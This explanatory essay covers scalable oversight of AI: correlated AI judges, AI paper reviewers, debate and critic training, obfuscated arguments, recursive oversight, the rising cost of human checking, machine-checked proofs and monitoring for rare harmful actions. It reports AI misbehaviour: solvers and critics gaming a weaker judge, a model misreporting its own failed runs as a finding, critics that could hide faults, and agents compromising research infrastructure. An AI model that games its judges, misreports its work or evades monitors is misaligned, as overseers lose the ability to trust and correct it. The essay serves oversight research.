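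Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated within panels made up of copies of one model. If $\rho$ is that correlation, averaging the scores of $n$ judges reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. On one benchmark, $\rho$ was about 0.7 for one family of models and about 0.95 for another. At 0.7, a panel of five is worth 1.3 independent judges, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1.43. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem across quite different systems. In 82 of 83 cases where a cheaper grading model was confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

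In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned.

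The best AI reviewer, which used GPT-5.2, also beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The scientists judged 60.0% of its criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the human. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and could include minor points. The AI reviewers also shared two weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't have. They often lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and misunderstood the conventions of a subfield. Both weaknesses would matter for the insurer's code and are reasons to pair an AI critic with a person.

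### What recursion adds to a single critic

A model in training can exploit a fixed critic just as it can exploit a fixed rater. Recursive oversight is meant to prevent this by improving the critic as the model improves.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide the closest test of that idea. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, rewarding it based on the verdicts of a weaker, fixed Gemini model. In one setup, the judge assessed solutions alone. In the other, the model being trained also acted as a critic. It earned more reward as a solver when the judge accepted a solution, and more as a critic when the judge rejected one.

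When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the reward rose while accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of that gap. Slower training might explain some of the extra stability, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs and used only half of each batch to train solutions.

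In early runs, the critic also exploited a weakness in the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The limit made training stable, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle fault or one that spans several files of code.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies two conditions under which a critic helps a judge. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Both conditions held for three of the five pairs of AI models, and in those pairs adding the critic cut the false-approval rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the answering model defend itself unopposed. The other two pairs showed no benefit. The pattern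 is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions probably apply to people as well, but the judge in this experiment was an AI model, and nobody has shown that human raters would stay accurate under the same pressure. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a developer who only needs better verdicts could probably stop after one critique.

### Efficient debate and arguments too tangled to check

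*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, debate lets people supervise very large pieces of work with very few judgements. In a simple version, one model sets out its work as a long series of small steps. A second model looks for a mistake and points to the step where it occurs, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is, so a 200-page contract takes no more judgements to check than a 20-page one. The model with the correct answer also needs little more computation to defend it than to find it. The proof covers human judgements that vary at random, and the researchers have formalised that part in the proof-checking language Lean.

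Debate would work on the insurer's code only if the review could be broken into steps that a person can judge correctly. Random mistakes are manageable, but a dishonest debater could win by exploiting mistakes the person makes consistently. Training would also have to produce an opponent that can find the faulty step and will reveal it.

The opponent may not be able to find the error. Suppose a model claims a huge number is prime and divides this into 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor within a certain range. If the number is really the product of two large primes, one of those claims is false. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding the range that contains the factor may be practically impossible for both sides. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't simply side with an opponent who says there must be an error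 somewhere, because an opponent could say the same about a sound argument. A claim that a program has no security holes could cause a similar problem, since it breaks down into many claims about parts of the program, of which perhaps only one is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. A dishonest model then can't exploit the opponent's uncertainty about an error that it can't locate itself. The guarantee requires that small changes in these estimates don't change the conclusion much, which may not hold for a program that a single bug can break. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that, in theory, a single model can also prove its work to a verifier with similar efficiency, so two competing models aren't always necessary. Neither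 paper shows that ordinary software reviews can meet the required conditions.

### Whether the developer must already trust the assistant

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that recursive oversight is circular. If a new system is safe because a safe assistant helped to train it, the developer first needs a safe assistant, and nobody has shown how to build one.

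The objection is weaker for claims that a person can check. If a critic reports that a certain input crashes the billing system, the expert can enter that input and see what happens. The critic doesn't need to be honest, or even usually right, as long as false alarms don't take up too much time. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only help worked similarly, since raters could read the quotations and judge for themselves.

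The objection is much stronger when the critic reports nothing. The expert can't tell whether the code is sound, the critic missed a fault, or the critic found a fault and didn't report it. The last case is especially worrying if the critic is a copy of the agent that wrote the code. Rewarding the critic for exposing faults, as Kenton and colleagues did, gives it an incentive to report them. People can also test critics with planted bugs, as they can human auditors. This provides a starting point that doesn't depend on trusting any AI system, but only for the kinds of bug people have thought of.

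As a safeguard, the post's author also suggests approving something only if both unaided and AI-assisted people judge it safe. Suppose unaided experts approve 30% of faulty code changes and assisted experts approve 20%. Requiring both approvals lets through at most 20%, and even a malicious assistant couldn't push the figure above 30%. If each group also approves 90% of sound changes, at least 80% of sound changes will pass. However, the developer pays for two reviews, and the unaided review doesn't protect against faults that unaided experts never see.

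### Where ordinary tools end and recursion begins

An expert who consults an AI critic is no longer giving direct human feedback, and the quality of the verdict now depends partly on the AI's judgement. An expert who runs the program's tests or uses a search engine is still giving direct human feedback, because the output of those tools isn't an opinion about the work. Someone who favours recursive oversight would therefore be partly right to say that the practical position concedes the argument as soon as its experts use AI tools.

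AI help for human raters makes oversight recursive only if the assisted judgements are used to train the next assistant. A developer who trains one critic on planted bugs and uses it for years is not doing recursive oversight.

A company could also end up practising recursive oversight without planning to. This happens if its raters use the current chatbot to check answers, their ratings train the next chatbot, and they then switch to that one. Contractors who secretly paste in a chatbot's critiques can have the same effect. In either case, the company may not be testing whether each new chatbot makes its raters more accurate, which a deliberate scheme would need to do.

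One way to keep improving the critic without recursion is to train it only on tasks with known answers, such as planted bugs or maths problems. Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this, rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned, but slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent and hard to persuade. This approach also depends on the critic's skill carrying over to tasks without known answers.

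## On which tasks better raters stop being enough

How long a developer can rely on human raters depends on the task. The table compares six kinds of task, with costs calculated at an assumed $111 an hour, as in the earlier budget example.

| Task | Can an expert judge the output? | Cost of checking | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers and writing | Usually | About $20 for ten minutes | Search results help raters check facts, but polish and flattery can sway them |
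| Expert professional work | Mostly, though experts often disagree | About $90 for 50 minutes | Experts still find serious faults in the best models' work, but models outperform physicians on some hard cases |
| Day-long software projects | Usually, with the code, the logs and enough time | $90 to $890, if a check takes 10% to 100% of a working day | Maintainers reject many code changes that pass the tests |
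| Original research | Often if the work is flawed, less often if it looks sound | From hours of reading to weeks of replication | Experts can point out errors in method, but the value of an idea may take months to emerge |
| Machine-checkable proofs | A computer checks the steps, and people check the statement | The time it takes to read the statement and its definitions | A proof checker has confirmed AI proofs of famous conjectures |
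| Rare harmful actions | Usually, once someone has found one | $888 for an eight-hour audit, but 375,000 clean audits to rule out a one-in-100,000 fault | AI agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 |

Human raters are best suited to short factual answers, because they can usually look up the claim. They also suit writing tasks, where much of what the developer wants to know is how readers react. But some short answers are hard to check, such as a two-word diagnosis that may only be confirmed or ruled out by a later test result.

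The figure for professional work comes from EuroExec, whose experts spent about 50 minutes grading each answer.

### Where experts still find the faults

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded the outputs by the standards they apply to one another (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it.

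The graders could also say what was wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rater who read only the write-up might well have approved it. Catching the mistake probably takes someone who knows how much output such a test needs, or who looks at the raw outputs.

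*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Human judgement still added something here that the models couldn't supply, because a developer who had used them as graders would have rewarded the worse work.

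No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, models will always fail the ones that are left.

The scores are also rising quickly. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best public model went from missing 35% of the requirements to missing 18% in about a month. Graders could still find those faults, but scores like these leave out any faults that every grader missed.

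Software provides similar evidence. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. They objected to poor code quality and broken conventions. Experienced programmers therefore still notice many problems that automatic tests miss.

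### How the cost of checking grows

The argument that better raters will soon stop being enough starts with the length of the tasks models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

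If that pace continues, the horizon $m$ months after November 2026 will be

$$H = 27 \times 2^{m/3.6} \text{ hours}$$

Suppose an expert needs a fixed fraction $\phi$ of that time to check the work. A check then takes $\phi H$ hours, so checking time also doubles every 3.6 months. In the table, $\phi$ is 10%.

| Months after November 2026 | Task length | Time per check | Cost per check | Checks in 10,000 expert hours |
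|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | $300 | 3,700 |
| 12 | 272 hours | 27 hours | $3,020 | 367 |
| 24 | 2,743 hours | 274 hours | $30,400 | 36 |

The 10% fraction and the idea that it stays fixed are both assumptions. The pace might also change. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. At that slower rate, a check would cost about $980 after a year instead of $3,020.

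A company that sells the model's work can cover the cost of checking, because it can charge more for a longer project and checking always costs 10% of what an expert at the same rate would charge to do the work. But training needs a certain number of judgements, so the total cost of checking rises as tasks get longer. Ye and Benton's research task took roughly 10,000 judgements. At that number, checking would cost about $3 million now, $30 million in a year and $304 million in two years.

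The delay could become a problem before the cost does. In two years, each judgement would take one expert 34 working days. Four rounds of training would then include more than six months of waiting for judgements, and the horizon would more than triple in that time. Several experts could divide up a project and finish sooner, but someone would still have to judge whether the parts work together.

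For some work, the fraction is far below 10%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that making the training 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that fail. Checking a claimed improvement only requires running the training again, which takes under two minutes on standard hardware. Even 100 runs would take little more than three hours of computer time. Repeating the runs is worthwhile because apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

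Checking other work may take a much larger fraction of the time spent producing it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of a prototype operating system that Fable 5.2 built in eight days by coordinating over 1,000 subagents. If 1,000 of them ran the whole time, they worked for 192,000 hours. Checking for 1% of that time would take one person about a year of full-time work. Anyone can see within minutes that the system starts and shows a login screen, but finding out whether its network code is secure takes much longer.

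EuroExec suggests a value in between. Grading one of its business memos takes 50 minutes, which is about 20% of the writing time if a manager needs four hours to write one. But the four hours is a guess, and a memo is much easier to read than a large program.

### What the 27-hour figure leaves out

METR's time horizon comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't measure the length of work that people now have to judge. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer could score every task in the original set, and those are the tasks on which a developer needs human raters least. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

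The longest tasks are also hard to measure. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and warns that people may disagree about whether such long work was done well. If they do, METR would face the same problem as a developer whose experts disagree.

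Success rates on everyday work are lower. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, up from 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the length of internal task agents complete 80% of the time is around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

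Naam argues that popular forecasts exaggerate what AI can do. His figures are less reassuring about oversight, because if an agent fails often, someone has to check all its work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

For now, people see much of this work while it is in progress. In OpenAI's September edition of *Research acceleration*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent halfway through learns how it produced the result. As agents need less help, developers will lose this information, which they now get with little extra effort.

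The total amount of work may strain reviewers before the length of any one task does. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a later figure of 5.7 agent days per researcher. At the later figure, checking would take up all of the researchers' time if it took 18% as long as the agents ran. At the August figure, the limit would be 32%. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of skilled human work, so these fractions aren't directly comparable with $\phi$.

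### Research whose value emerges later

According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one was not at all sure that his advantage in picking ideas would last. The researchers were judging their own abilities, but METR's staff reached a similar view of AI judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

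Rejecting research is easier than approving it. An expert who finds that 22% of the runs failed because of a bad setting can reject the result at once, but one who finds no error still doesn't know whether the idea will work on a larger model or whether another direction would have been better. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be integrated, but found many of them unoriginal.

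Part of this difficulty would remain without the rater gap. If neither the model nor the expert can predict whether an idea will work, an AI critic probably can't either, and somebody has to run the experiment. Recursive oversight could help where the model has relevant information, such as that it tried 40 analyses and reported only the one that worked. An expert with enough time could also find this in a complete log.

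Agents' success at research work varies widely by task. At OpenAI, they succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29% of the time at building the environments where models are trained and tested. Building these environments includes making the automatic checks that could relieve human raters, so for now people still have to do much of that work.

### Proofs that a computer checks

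Mathematical proofs can be checked without better raters or recursive oversight. In the proof-checking language Lean, a person or a model can write a proof precisely enough for a small program to confirm every step. The check doesn't depend on how clever the author is or how persuasive the explanation sounds, so the false-approval rate for faulty steps should be close to zero and should stay there as models improve.

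AI systems have now proved famous conjectures this way. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems, along with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) recounts that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. Claude and Levent Alpoge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

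At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 48,000 hours to read the longer version and 211 hours to read the shorter one. The shorter proof should be more useful to mathematicians who want to understand it. The length hardly matters for checking the steps, because a computer checks them.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist and the claim is therefore trivially true. A careless definition can make a more important theorem trivial in the same way, by leaving nothing that meets its conditions, and no one may notice. Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. For example, Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0 when working with natural numbers, which can't be negative.

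A model rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts could exploit such mistakes, particularly if it writes the statement itself. Statements are safest when experts write them, or check them line by line along with the definitions and any added assumptions. This is practical for a famous conjecture, since mathematicians have agreed for decades on what it means. The effort depends on the length of the statement and definitions, so a proof ten times as long needn't take longer to review.

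The same approach can work for some software. A few lines are enough to specify that a program must sort a list correctly, but a specification for an insurer's billing system could run to hundreds of pages. If it omitted the convention of counting the actual days in a year, a model could prove that its program meets the specification even though the program charges customers the wrong amount.

Proof checking, like running a program's tests, is compatible with direct human feedback. It replaces human raters on a task they do badly and leaves them a smaller one they can do well. Experts still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting or a proof is useful for other problems.

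### Rare harmful actions

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to its September report, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with significant new restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

An expert can recognize an unacceptable action without being smarter than the agent that took it, but random audits will usually miss the action if it is very rare, however skilled the auditors are. A shortage of examples also makes high reliability hard to measure. METR doesn't report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because doing so would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

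OpenAI responded by hardening and testing its research environments and expanding its monitoring. A monitor can check every session and flag the suspicious ones for a person to review, which uses expert time much more efficiently than random sampling. Tighter permissions can also block a harmful action even if nobody notices the attempt.

Better raters alone are therefore already not enough for this task. That doesn't make recursive oversight necessary, since a monitor can follow simple rules, such as raising an alarm when an agent contacts a forbidden address. But simple rules catch only the actions somebody anticipated, and an AI monitor could share the agent's blind spots.

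### Signs a developer could measure

A developer can learn that its raters are falling behind before a disaster happens. The table lists four measurements and the readings that would show better raters are no longer enough. Each reading applies only if the developer has already tried the best experts it can hire and given them as long as they want, because otherwise a worrying result may only mean that experts need more time.

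| Measurement | Reading that shows failure |
|---|---|
| Agreement between quick and exhaustive expert review | Quick review no longer separates good work from bad, and separate exhaustive reviews disagree about as often as quick ones |
| Detection of planted errors | Experts find fewer errors with each new model, and extra hours don't help |
| False approval by model generation | A larger share of the newer model's approved work is wrong, or raters approve some kind of error more often than correct work |
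| Faults found only after approval | These faults become more common, and experts who review the work again still miss them |

For the first measurement, experts could judge 200 outputs at the speed that training requires. A separate team would then rerun the code or repeat the analysis, taking as long as it needed, and decide which outputs were correct. This gives the correct-approval rate $t$ and the false-approval rate $f$ for quick review. If the two are nearly equal, quick verdicts contain almost no useful information. The developer can still switch to slower review if two teams, each reviewing exhaustively and separately, usually reach the same answer.

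This test gets harder as models improve. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about 20 errors. If quick reviewers approve 12 of those errors, the estimate of $f$ is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Exhaustive reviews of all 200 outputs, at 27 hours each, would cost about $600,000. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, reviewers would find about four errors for the same cost.

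Testing reviewers with planted errors takes less work, because the developer already knows where the errors are. The errors need to resemble the mistakes that models now make. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick finds that the newest Claude model's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts, and are harder to describe. Inserting a wrong date or a misplaced minus sign would therefore be a poor test of whether reviewers can catch the model's real faults. A developer could instead plant mistakes that exhaustive review found in the same model's earlier work.

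The developer could then give some reviewers one hour, others four and others 16, and compare how many errors they find. This is the kind of evidence Shlegeris asked for. If the share of errors found keeps rising with more time, the developer can improve oversight by paying for longer reviews, but if it levels off at 30%, longer reviews are mostly a waste of money.

To compare generations, the developer should change only the model, keeping the tasks, raters and time limit the same. A rise in $f$ alone doesn't show failure. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and $t$ stays the same, $f$ can slightly more than double before approved work gets worse. The developer should also calculate $f$ separately for each kind of error, to see whether any meets the tipping condition.

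The last measurement counts failures that surface after raters have approved the work. The developer collects crashes, complaints, failed replications and security incidents that appear within, say, 90 days of approval, so that older work doesn't look worse just because it has had longer to fail. It then mixes the faulty outputs with sound ones and gives them to experts who have full logs and no time limit but don't know which outputs are faulty. If the experts find the faults, the original review was too hasty or lacked evidence. If they approve the faulty work too, better raters or more time would probably not have prevented the failure. The count misses faults that never come to light, such as a backdoor that nobody has used yet.
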